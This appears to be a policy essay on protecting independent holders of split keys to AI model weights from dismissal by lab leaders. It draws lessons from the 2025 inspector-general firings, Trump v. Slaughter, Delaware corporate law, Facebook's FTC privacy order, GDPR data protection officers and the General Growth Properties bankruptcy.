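On the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress notice or reasons. The White House personnel office sent each of them a two-sentence email stating that "due to changing priorities" their positions were terminated, "effective immediately". Department heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a record of the lawsuit that followed.

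Mike Ware, who chaired the inspectors general's council and was among those dismissed, replied the same day that the email was not legally sufficient. He was probably right, but he could no longer get into his office. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reports that the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for the missing notice and reasons, and that the White House still hadn't answered by September. The White House told the press that the dismissed group were "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

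Some of the dismissed officials had been examining companies owned by Elon Musk, who was then advising Trump on cutting the government. The Defense Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, had opened a review of whether SpaceX followed rules for protecting state secrets, and the Agriculture Department's office had investigated Neuralink, according to American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*. American Oversight is an advocacy group, and dismissing 17 inspectors general at once will interrupt work that is awkward for an ally whatever the motive, so the overlap proves little about why they were dismissed. The dismissal of Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development, is more telling, because he lost his job without explanation in early February, soon after his office reported on the consequences of dismantling the agency.

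More removals followed. Later in 2025, *Protect Our Watchdogs Act*, House Oversight Democrats' summary of a proposed law, put the total at 18 inspectors general across 19 agencies.

Trump also replaced the acting heads of three offices in 2025. At the Education Department, acting inspector general René Rocque had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. The 2022 limits allowed Trump to replace her as long as her successor already worked in an inspector general's office. Early that year, Lawfare (2025) predicted that these limits would make it hard, though not impossible, to install loyalists. The limits at least rule out someone like Elliott, who came from the department's own management.

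### *Storch v. Hegseth*

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general, including Storch, Ware and Grimm, sued on February 12, 2025. They asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, to stop the departments from obstructing them, and to award back pay.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled on September 24, eight months after the email. She wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious," but refused to reinstate anyone.

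An injunction requires irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or another remedy can't put right later. Reyes reasoned that if Trump had obeyed the law, the plaintiffs would have kept their jobs for only 30 more days. If she reinstated them, he could send Congress a proper notice and remove them a month later. She held that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm. In March she had asked the plaintiffs what they stood to gain, given that they might spend those 30 days on leave.

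The government also argued that the notice rule interfered with the president's constitutional powers. Reyes didn't decide that question, but she described limits on presidential removal as being on "thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. She put the rest of the case, including back pay, on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

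That decision came on June 29, 2026, and favored the president (Newhouse 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Two weeks later the parties in Storch's case filed a joint report on how to proceed. On July 20 Reyes told both sides to request, by August 3, a conference for the week of August 24 on their motions for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. As of July 22, when the Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the docket, she had not ruled on back pay, and the plaintiffs had been out of office for 18 months.

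By the time of her September 2025 ruling, Trump had nominated successors at five of the eight departments, and the Senate had confirmed one, Cheryl Mason at Veterans Affairs. Democrats objected that Mason had been a senior adviser to the secretary she would oversee (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*).

Reyes's reasoning matters to anyone drafting a charter, because a court enforcing a notice rule can restore only what the rule protects. The inspectors general had a right to 30 days' notice, so they could regain at most 30 days in office, which Reyes found too little to justify ordering their reinstatement. Lisa Cook, who had for-cause protection, kept her seat while she sued.

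A keyholder would have a better argument for irreparable harm than an inspector general, since 30 days is ample time to copy the weights, but would have to present it to a judge within days.

### Cutting off the council

The inspectors general share a council, which recommends candidates for vacant posts, investigates misconduct by its own members and runs a website where the public can read reports from across the government. In the fall of 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's funding, MeriTalk reported. The shared website went offline, along with many of the individual offices' sites. The budget office restored the funding in November.

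No removal rule covers this, whether it requires notice or cause. It matters because a notice-and-reasons rule relies on publicity, and the council had published the first objection to the January dismissals. A custody charter that relies on announcements should provide for a website that the company neither hosts nor pays for month by month. The company could pay several years of the website's costs at the start, as with the keyholders' pay.

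The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had also lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024, according to figures from the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service cited in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). The dismissals can't explain all of that loss, since the whole federal workforce was being cut, but even an inspector general with a secure job can find out little without staff.

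### Does notice deter anyone?

On this record the rule can look worthless, yet there is some evidence that presidents hesitate to remove a watchdog in public.

Removals were rare for a long time. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) lists four permanent inspectors general whom presidents moved to dismiss between 2008 and the end of 2024: Walpin, Atkinson, Linick and Dickman. The notice period may not explain much of this, because formal removals were also rare before 2008. The count also omits officials who resigned under threat.

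A dispute in 1981 seems to have mattered more. On the day he took office, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 serving inspectors general. Leading members of both parties on the responsible House committee complained that this would make the job political. Reagan then renominated five of the 15, and the dispute died down. In 1988 and 1992, senators from both parties wrote to the incoming president saying they expected inspectors general to stay. Every new president left them in place until 2025. For most of that time the law required no advance notice, so presidents probably held back because they expected a fight with Congress.

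Publicity has also reversed a replacement. Just Security's *Congress Should Take Steps to Protect the Independence of Inspectors General* mentions attempts during Trump's first term to install loyalists as acting inspectors general at the Education and Interior departments, both of which failed. At Education, in early 2019, the White House chose the department's deputy general counsel, then backed down within days after Democrats in Congress objected. Sandra Bruce, the acting inspector general it had tried to replace, was still there six years later and became one of the eight plaintiffs in Storch's case.

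Even the removals of 2020 suggest that the rule had some effect. Trump sent Congress the required letters about Atkinson and Linick, though he got around the waiting period by putting them on leave. In 2025 he sent nothing. The law was stricter by then, but his party controlled both houses of Congress, and there was little sign that they would penalize him. Grassley signed the letter asking for reasons and got no answer. The Senate could have refused to confirm any new inspectors general until the answer came, but it went on to confirm them anyway.

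Congress can use its control over funding effectively to support inspectors general. When the Commerce Department threatened to withhold records from its inspector general, Congress used the funding of the department's top lawyer as leverage, and the inspector general got the records, according to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch*.

A notice-and-reasons rule therefore delays a removal and makes it public, but it protects the office-holder only if somebody with power uses the delay and publicity. The rule probably deters leaders who expect a penalty, but those who have already decided to seize control of a model would care little about a month of bad press.

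### Notice in a custody charter

At a company, drafters can choose who receives the notice, and should start with people who can act on the dismissal. Journalists can embarrass a chief executive. An outside body that appoints the successor can make the dismissal pointless, and the other keyholders can decline to issue a new share. A large customer, insurer or lender can also have power if its contract lets it withdraw when the company dismisses a keyholder over its objection. Notice that goes only to a board the founder controls is a formality.

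The notice period has to be long enough for these people to act, and thirty days is short for a board that meets every quarter. In 2020 Just Security suggested 60 or even 90 days for inspectors general, and suggested that their council check the president's stated grounds and publish its findings before the period ended. The same arrangement would suit keyholders, because readers of the notice otherwise have only the company's account of what happened.

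Notice periods can also run at the same time. Suppose all seven keyholders refuse a request that needs five approvals, and the lab leaders choose the replacements. With a 30-day notice period, the leaders can dismiss five keyholders at once and have the five replacements they need in place on day 31. If the charter allows only one notice at a time, replacing five keyholders takes 150 days. Outsiders would also expect the second and third dismissals, and might more readily believe that something was wrong.

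During the notice period the keyholder must keep their share and vote. Otherwise a company can do what the White House did to Atkinson, perhaps by suspending the keyholder's access as a security risk. There will be real emergencies, as there may have been with Dickman, but the outside panel should declare them, using its power of emergency suspension, rather than lab leaders.

Fine's case shows the risk of tying a keyholder's seat to another job. If the charter reserves a seat for the head of a particular university laboratory that the company funds, the company may be able to change the keyholder by getting the laboratory's head replaced. The charter should instead appoint a named person for a fixed term and let that person keep the seat after changing jobs.

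The charter should bar the company from naming an acting replacement. Anyone who fills a seat at short notice should come from the outside bodies' reserve list.

Congress's rule on unfinished work is worth copying in full. Whenever a keyholder leaves early, the remaining keyholders would have 15 days to report to the outside appointers which requests were pending and how the departing keyholder had voted on each. Lab leaders could still dismiss a keyholder for refusing a request, but they could no longer present the dismissal as a routine change. The report would have to omit some technical details, and it should go to the appointers in confidence because it would reveal how people voted.

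The charter should also state that a dismissal without proper notice has no effect, and that the full notice period restarts when a correct notice arrives. American law did not specify what happens if a president ignores the notice rule, so eight inspectors general had to argue the question in court while other people did their work.

The duty to give reasons is the weakest part if it stands alone. Trump openly explained why he had removed Atkinson, and a chief executive could likewise write that a keyholder had refused too many requests. That dismissal would be valid under a rule that required only notice and reasons. The duty becomes useful once the charter forbids some reasons. If the charter bars dismissal for refusing a request, lab leaders who want to punish a refusal have to give a different reason, in writing and in detail, and an outside panel can check whether it is true.

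## Choosing the legal form that makes the protection binding

The legal form of a custody charter largely determines who can change it, who can sue over it and what a judge will order. A charter can forbid lab leaders from dismissing a keyholder for refusing a request, and can set up a panel to enforce the ban, but leaders who can amend the charter can delete both. If a court will only award damages when a company breaks the ban, a rich company can pay them and dismiss the keyholder anyway.

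American commissioners' protection came from a federal statute, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to grant it. The ruling limits how far Congress may restrict the president's power over executive officers. Because it doesn't limit what a company may promise in its own documents, it threatens a keyholder office inside the federal government far more than a private one.

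### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission without citing any of the grounds that the statute allowed. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled for the estate in 1935. This is the best-known victory for removal protection, but it produced only back pay. Because Humphrey had died, no court had to decide whether to reinstate him.

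To reach the decision, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court had to distinguish the case from one it had decided only nine years earlier. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it had let a president fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that the law required. The justices reasoned that a postmaster was an executive official, whereas the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members had to answer only to Congress and the courts. Dozens of agencies came to have similar protection.

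The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes how the Court later narrowed this exception. In 1988 the justices remarked that the commission's powers would by then be considered executive, at least to some degree. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites cases from 2020 and 2021 in which the Court struck down removal protection for the single directors of the consumer finance and housing finance agencies. The Court did not overrule *Humphrey's Executor* in either case.

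In March 2025 President Trump fired two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, writing only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on accountability. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so officers who use that power are using the president's. If the president can remove them, voters can hold the president responsible for what they do. Roberts quoted James Madison on a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the president, and from the president to the public. An officer whom the president can't fire breaks that chain. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and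 sues for penalties, and Roberts counted all of that as executive work.

He also denied that protected agencies are free of politics. He argued that insulating officials from the president tends to make them more dependent on Congress, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the Constitutional Convention never debated it. Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She argued that the founders disagreed about removal and that such mixed evidence couldn't justify overturning more than a century of practice. She also predicted "chaos" over which officials the ruling covers.

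Her sharpest question was why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. The majority answered that the Reserve follows the historical example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without being fully under presidential control. The Court confirmed that exception the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. The exception offers keyholders very little, because no early American institution guarded anything like model weights. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer analogy, and DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists it among the agencies whose protection is now open to challenge.

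### The first cases after the ruling

On June 30 the Court declined to hear an appeal by Cathy Harris, the former chair of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of federal employees. The president can now dismiss the board's members at will. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the board has stopped calling itself independent, and that its two remaining members have held that they can't hear cases from employees whom an agency can describe as "inferior officers". According to Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB*, lawyers also expect members of the National Labor Relations Board to lose their protection from removal. A panel that reviews keyholders' dismissals could become similarly ineffective if the company can dismiss the panel's members.

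Shira Perlmutter has kept her post at the Copyright Office for now, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). Her case is about who may remove her. Her lawyers' account, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction Preserving Register of Copyrights* (2026), says she argues that only the Librarian of Congress can do so, and that Todd Blanche was not lawfully the acting Librarian. A custody charter should likewise name the one body that can remove a keyholder and bar anyone from exercising that power in an acting capacity.

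The ruling also left open whether Congress can restrict the removal of inferior officers, who exercise significant authority but work under a superior. Michael Nachmanoff, a federal judge in Virginia, soon held that it still can. His case concerned Mary Comans, who lost her job as chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency in February 2025. He relied on an 1886 precedent about a naval cadet engineer whom the Navy had dismissed to save money. The question is far from settled, and an appeals court was due to consider the firing of two immigration judges in the fall, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

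Congress might therefore try to protect federal keyholders from removal by making them inferior officers. But Baker and colleagues defend such protection for inferior officers partly because a superior can override their decisions. If a department head can override a keyholder's refusal, the department head doesn't need to fire the keyholder, and protection from removal wouldn't make the refusal binding.

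### A federal keyholder office

The majority stated that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, though it did not fully define that power. How the ruling would apply to a federal keyholder office depends on what Congress asks the office to do.

Suppose a law forbids companies to unlock their most powerful models unless five of seven federal keyholders agree. Keyholders who refused would be using authority from an act of Congress to stop a private company from using its own property. This fits the Court's phrase almost exactly, so the president could probably fire them.

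Suppose a company voluntarily gives key shares to a federal office, with no law requiring it to. The office's position is better because it isn't enforcing a mandate against anyone. It still isn't safe, because the phrase describes one clear case of executive power without defining that power's limits. In *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges considered a nonprofit institute that Congress had created to promote peace. The institute hosted talks and gave grants, and it regulated nobody. The judges found that it probably exercised substantial executive power anyway, because it was conducting foreign policy. The order was preliminary and came a year before *Slaughter*, but a government could make a similar argument about an office guarding models with military uses.

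Congress could instead charter a private body. The Supreme Court has noted that not every body Congress creates has governmental power, giving the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples. Under the D.C. Circuit's three-part test, a corporation is part of the government if a special law creates it, it serves governmental objectives, and the government permanently keeps the right to appoint most of its directors. Congress could design a custody corporation to fail the third part by letting universities and scientific academies appoint the majority. But if Congress then gave the corporation power to bind AI companies, the companies could object that a private body was regulating them.

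It is safer for Congress to require companies to have independent keyholders and let private bodies choose them. The keyholders would then be private people doing a private job. But an agency under the president would enforce the requirement, and it might choose not to.

Any federal version needs a fallback clause. When the Court has found a removal protection unconstitutional, it has usually struck out the protection and left the rest of the statute in place. Congress could therefore give an office power because it trusted the office's independence, and later find the office under the president's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power had it foreseen this. To take the power back, Congress may need enough votes to override a veto. A keyholder law could avoid this problem by stating that if its removal protection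 is struck down, the federal keyholders lose their authority and private substitutes named in advance replace them.

The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum and supermajority rules, which the decision did not cast doubt on. These rules could provide much of the protection. If a statute requires five approvals and the Senate must confirm every keyholder, a president who has four approvals and fires the three keyholders who refused still needs a Senate-confirmed replacement to get a fifth.

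### Private legal forms

Outside government, the choice of legal form depends mostly on how the protection can be amended and what remedies are available if it is breached. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, so the table assumes Delaware law where it matters. "Certificate of incorporation" is Delaware's name for a company's founding charter.

| Form | Who can amend it | Who can sue | Likely remedy for a wrongful removal |
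|---|---|---|---|
| Employment or service contract | The company and the keyholder together | Either of them | Money |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and usually the board | Stockholders, directors, or an officer whose title is disputed | Return to office, if the bylaw is valid and still in force |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and stockholders, plus any class of stock with a veto | The same people | Return to office |
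| Trust | Whoever the trust document names, or sometimes a court | Trustees, beneficiaries or a named enforcer | Return to office, and orders protecting the property |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general and the company | The attorney general | An order to comply |
| Statute outside the United States | That country's legislature | Whoever the statute names | Depends on the statute; may include annulling the removal |

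#### Employment and service contracts

Courts in the United States and Britain rarely force an employer to take back someone it has dismissed. Instead, they award lost pay, less what the person earns elsewhere. A keyholder on $300,000 a year with four years left could recover at most $1.2 million in pay, a small sum for a large AI company.

The keyholder can also sign the protection away, perhaps in a settlement that includes a generous payment and a promise of silence. Making the outside appointers parties to the contract helps, because the company then needs their signatures as well as the keyholder's.

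A contract is still useful for pay, legal costs and confidentiality. It can also state that the company has no claim to the device holding the key share. That helps because judges are more willing to order someone to leave property alone than to order two people to keep working together.

#### Bylaws

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) shows that even an effective bylaw may matter little in the end. Congress set up CPB as a private nonprofit, with directors whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. On April 28, 2025, the White House emailed three of its five sitting directors to dismiss them.

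According to Radio Ink's *CPB Restores Board Members Even As Court Declines Injunction*, local nonprofit law lets whoever appoints a director remove that director unless the bylaws provide otherwise, and CPB's bylaws did not. The board then passed a bylaw that, as CPB (2025) describes it, prevents anyone, including the president, from removing a director unless two thirds of the other directors agree.

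On June 8 Judge Randolph Moss accepted the new bylaw but held that it did not apply to the April dismissals. He also refused an injunction, partly because any replacements would need Senate confirmation, which would probably take longer than the lawsuit. Stempel reported for Reuters that the three could nevertheless keep their seats. Moss observed that a president who can't appoint replacements alone can't use removal as "an effective tool for altering board policy". The same reasoning supports keeping lab leaders out of keyholder appointments.

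Congress then withdrew more than $1 billion in funding. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 because the corporation was dissolving, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump*.

CPB's board wrote its protection into the bylaws within weeks, and a board that lab leaders control could delete a similar protection as quickly. Bylaws therefore suit meeting procedures and forms, but the removal clause should go somewhere harder to change.

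#### The certificate of incorporation

If keyholders are made directors, a chief executive will find it hard to dismiss them, and in Delaware their fellow directors can't vote them out. But stockholders with a majority of the votes can generally remove a director with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, whose members stockholders can remove only for cause unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

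A company can't make its directors harder to remove just by writing a stronger rule into its own governing documents. In 2015 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a clause allowing directors to be removed only for cause at VAALCO Energy, whose board was no longer staggered. In 2017 the court struck down a Nutrisystem bylaw that required a two-thirds vote to remove a director.

Even a staggered board gives limited protection against a founder who controls most of the votes. Amending the certificate requires a board proposal and stockholder approval, so the founder can gradually elect a friendly board, have it propose an end to staggering, vote for the proposal and then remove the keyholder without cause.

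Delaware law allows two ways to prevent this. The certificate can require a supermajority for certain amendments, and repealing that requirement then takes the same supermajority. Or it can create a special class of stock, held by outsiders, whose consent is needed for those amendments. If the certificate also lets that class elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

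Keyholders should not be directors. A director has duties to the company and its stockholders, which could make it harder to refuse a profitable request. The certificate of incorporation can instead give specified powers to people who aren't on the board, so it could establish the keyholders, their terms and the outside panel directly. It should also call the keyholders officers, because an officer whose removal is in dispute can ask the Court of Chancery for a fast ruling. The court often orders both sides to leave things as they are until it decides. No keyholder has tried this, but it is the most promising corporate route to staying in office during a dispute.

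Anthropic has used a special class of stock for a related purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog ailabwatch about the version in force in 2024, points to "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic may have changed these terms since. Anyone judging a certificate should first look for such a clause, then work out whether lab leaders and friendly investors together have enough votes to use it.

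Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form permits directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose. The form doesn't require them to protect a keyholder, and in Delaware only stockholders with sizable holdings can sue to enforce the balance.

#### Trusts

In a trust, one party hands property to trustees, who must use it for a stated purpose. The company could transfer the devices that hold the key shares, along with enough money to pay the keyholders for several years. If the trust is irrevocable and the company keeps no power over it, the company cannot rewrite the terms or dismiss the trustees. A court can reverse an improper removal and stop anyone from taking the property.

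However, someone has to bring the case, and a trust for the benefit of humanity has no particular beneficiary who can sue. Attorneys general can enforce charitable trusts but may choose not to. Delaware also lets a trust document name its own enforcer, and the outside appointers are the obvious choice.

A trust that holds the key doesn't control everything the company does, so the certificate of incorporation, or a contract with the trustees, must forbid the company to keep a usable copy of the weights elsewhere. Combining the trust with such a ban looks stronger than relying on any single document, provided that amending one document can't cancel the protections in the others.

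#### Agreements with an attorney general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from it. Under the terms Delaware announced, the nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the for-profit company's directors and can also remove them. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

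Congress received notice when presidents removed inspectors general but mostly did not act on it. Notice to an attorney general is more valuable because an attorney general can go to court. The nonprofit board's power to remove the company's directors is weaker than it sounds, because the two boards overlap heavily and people rarely vote to remove themselves. OpenAI promised only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not also sit on the company's board.

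An attorney general can also agree to relax the terms, or decline to enforce them against a large local employer. Delaware and California both elect their attorneys general, so a successor may have other priorities. An agreement that covers keyholders should let them sue on their own behalf and require public notice before any amendment.

#### Statutes outside the United States

The American president's removal power does not stop a foreign parliament from protecting keyholders against removal. The Latvian central bank case shows how strong such protection can be. The statute that the European court applied there is harder to change than an ordinary national law because it is part of the European Union's treaties, and no single government can repeal it.

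Foreign law poses its own risks. In Britain, for example, a simple majority of shareholders can remove a director regardless of the director's contract, which is another reason not to put keyholders on the board.

A foreign judge can protect a keyholder's post and a device kept in the judge's country, but can't easily control a data center in Texas. That may be enough if the key is properly split. If five of seven keyholders must approve, and three live under laws that protect them, the company can't get five approvals over the objection of those three. The three should live in different countries, though, so that no single foreign government could press all of them to refuse.

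### Who could still remove a keyholder

The accountability argument in *Slaughter* has a counterpart in private companies. Stockholders own the company and elect its directors, who hire the chief executive. A keyholder whom none of them can dismiss could block an urgent security repair, or a model that would help cure a disease, and the people harmed by the mistake could do nothing about it.

Part of this argument is weaker for a company than for a government. Voters choose the president, but nobody outside the company chooses a founder with a controlling stake, and most people a stolen or misused model could harm own no voting shares. Keyholders also have less power than commissioners. They can't write rules or sue anyone, and a refusal has no effect unless at least three of them agree.

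Roberts's point about dependence is harder to answer. Keyholders who are independent of lab leaders will depend more on whoever appoints, pays or judges them. Anthropic says its existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, so the trustees depend mainly on one another. A custody charter can split this dependence between the outside appointers and the removal panel, neither of which can unlock the weights.

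The panel can remove a corrupt or absent keyholder, but it cannot remove three honest ones who refuse every request because they are too cautious, since that is not cause for removal. The company might wait years for one of their terms to expire.

For this case the charter could include an override, although lab leaders could use any override to attack the scheme. Owners shouldn't be able to use it alone, because the founder may own most of the company. One version would require three quarters of the votes held by stockholders unconnected to the lab leaders, and a majority of the outside appointers. It would take effect after six months and would only vacate seats, which the appointers would then fill in the normal way. It could never approve a request. A company that needed to act quickly would find this very frustrating, and some investors would refuse to accept it.

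Whichever legal form is chosen, elected governments could still override the protections that shield keyholders from lab leaders. A legislature can change the law under which a private charter operates, or order a company to dismantle the scheme, much as Congress ended CPB by cutting off its money even though the directors' seats were protected.

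## Company officers who already have protection from executives

Some private companies have had people whom executives weren't supposed to be able to remove. Facebook agreed in 2019 to protect the officials who oversee its privacy program. European law protects the employees who check how a company handles personal data. Lenders to an American mall owner required it to have independent managers who had to consent to any bankruptcy. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority over its chief executive. Three of the four OpenAI directors who used that authority lost their seats, as did the mall owner's independent managers, and in neither case did anyone break the rules governing those seats.

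### Facebook's privacy committee

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier privacy order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had misled users about how much control they had over their data and what it shared with outsiders, and had failed to run a reasonable privacy program.

The settlement also changed how Facebook governs itself, for at least 20 years. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), the full board can add or remove a member of its privacy committee only if a nominating committee of outside directors recommends it. Facebook must name compliance officers to run the privacy program, and it can remove one only if a majority of the privacy committee votes for it. The same rule protects the outside assessor who checks the program every two years. The assessor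 meets the committee each quarter without management present.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, can't remove a privacy officer on his own. Removing a member of the privacy committee from the board is harder still. According to the FTC's press release, this takes a supermajority of the board, but the order itself requires two thirds of the shareholders' votes. The shareholder vote is the stronger protection, because a chief executive often has more influence over fellow directors than over outside investors. Zuckerberg controlled more than half of the votes but less than two thirds, so he would have needed other shareholders to agree.

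The two-thirds rule applies when a member is removed for something they did in good faith for the committee, or when someone gives another reason to get around the rule. An ordinary majority, which Zuckerberg had, is enough to remove a member for a genuinely unrelated reason. A dispute would therefore depend on the motive for the removal, which is hard for a dismissed director to prove. A custody charter could copy the clause on pretexts but make the company prove that its reason is genuine.

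A larger gap in the order is that the two-thirds rule protects the privacy committee but not the nominating committee that chooses it. A shareholder with a majority of the votes could remove the nominators from the board. The order restricts whom the board may nominate, but it doesn't expressly stop that shareholder from electing somebody else. Keyholders would have the same problem if a charter protected them but not the people who appoint them.

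Facebook can't amend the two-thirds rule while the order lasts, and the FTC can go to court if the company tries. Zuckerberg must also sign a certificate of compliance every quarter. But Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the settlement. In a copy of the dissent obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2019), he called the immunity it gave Facebook's officers and directors for past violations "a giveaway".

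The order took effect in April 2020, and no dispute over removing a committee member or compliance officer has become public since. That could mean the rule deters executives, or that the protected officials have never been much of an obstacle. The order entitles the privacy committee to briefings and reports, but gives it no power to stop a product. It also does not change the directors' ordinary duties to the company and its shareholders.

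In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order. The FTC relied partly on the outside assessor, who had found gaps in the privacy program, and proposed tighter restrictions, which Meta fought in court. The assessor evidently felt free to report bad news, which is some evidence that the protection works. But acting on such a report is up to the FTC, and since June 2026 the president has been able to fire its commissioners at will.

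### Data protection officers in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, often an employee, who advises them on privacy law and checks that they follow it. Article 38(3) forbids organizations from dismissing or penalizing these officers for performing their tasks.

The GDPR rules out only one reason for dismissing a data protection officer, and a company can usually offer another. In 2018 the German engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer with ordinary notice, saying that it was reorganizing and would outsource the work. Under the GDPR alone, the officer would have had to argue that the reorganization was a pretext.

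German law is stricter than the GDPR. If a company is legally required to have a data protection officer, it can dismiss that officer only for "good cause", meaning something serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz*, German law required Leistritz to have an officer, but the GDPR didn't. The German courts asked the EU's highest court whether a country may give officers more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does.

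In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national law may give data protection officers more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does, even when the dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's work. But according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, national law can't force a company to keep an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or no longer does the job as the GDPR requires.

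The case is a good argument for combining a ban on punishing refusals with a closed list of grounds for removal in a custody charter. It's also a reason to state in the charter that reorganizing the company, outsourcing custody or abolishing a keyholder's post isn't cause for removal.

The *X-FAB Dresden* ruling of February 2023 was less favorable to officers. X-FAB, a chipmaker, had dismissed a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees. A state privacy regulator had urged the dismissal because it considered the two roles incompatible. The Court of Justice again accepted the German good-cause rule. But it said that officers have a conflict of interest if another role lets them decide why and how the company processes personal data, because they would then be checking their own decisions. It left the case to the German courts, and later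 that year Germany's Federal Labor Court held that the two roles were incompatible and that the company could dismiss the officer.

The ruling makes sense, but a rule meant to keep officers independent had become a ground for removing one. A company could do the same to a keyholder, for example by putting the keyholder on an internal committee and then objecting to the conflict of interest. A conflict that the company created, or knew about when the keyholder took office, shouldn't be a ground for removal unless the keyholder has refused to give up the other role.

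German courts can declare a dismissal void, so the officer keeps the job. This is a better remedy than the damages an American employee could usually expect, but it is slow. The Court of Justice ruled in *Leistritz* almost four years after the company gave the officer notice.

Evidence on whether officers feel protected is thin. EFDPO's *European Court of Justice (ECJ) ruling strengthens the role* (2022) quotes Thomas Spaeing, chair of the German officers' association, who welcomes the "security" that *Leistritz* gives both companies and employees. An association can be expected to praise a ruling that makes its members harder to fire. When data protection authorities across Europe surveyed officers in 2023, most of those who answered said that nobody instructed them how to do the job, although the authorities also found that some officers lacked sufficient resources or independence. Such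 a survey mostly misses officers whom companies have already pushed out.

Companies also have less reason to push out data protection officers than they would have to push out keyholders. An officer can advise against a project and report it to a regulator, but the company can go ahead anyway.

### The independent managers at General Growth Properties

General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 shopping centers across the United States. It typically put each mall in a separate subsidiary with its own mortgage, to protect that mall's lender from trouble elsewhere in the group. Many of these subsidiaries had to have two independent managers and needed every manager's written consent to file for bankruptcy. On paper, this gave each independent manager a veto, which a single keyholder in a five-of-seven scheme doesn't have.

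The bankruptcy judge, Allan Gropper (2009), wrote in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* that a firm called Corporation Service Company supplied at least two independent managers, who between them served on the boards of more than 150 subsidiaries. By early 2009 the market for refinancing mall mortgages had collapsed, and General Growth was considering bankruptcy. At subsidiaries that needed independent consent, it replaced Corporation Service Company's managers with Charles Cremens and John Howard, whom it described as seasoned and knowledgeable about restructuring. Most of the subsidiaries' boards voted for bankruptcy on April 15, and the first 360 companies in the group filed the next day.

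On April 16, General Growth wrote to Corporation Service Company that the managers had been dismissed effective March 4. The managers had not known about their dismissal for those six weeks.

General Growth had respectable reasons for replacing the original managers, who faced a complicated decision and didn't appear to know anything about real estate. The company's president said it had kept the change quiet because publicity might have revealed its plans. Lab leaders replacing a keyholder could give similar, and possibly true, explanations about expertise and secrecy.

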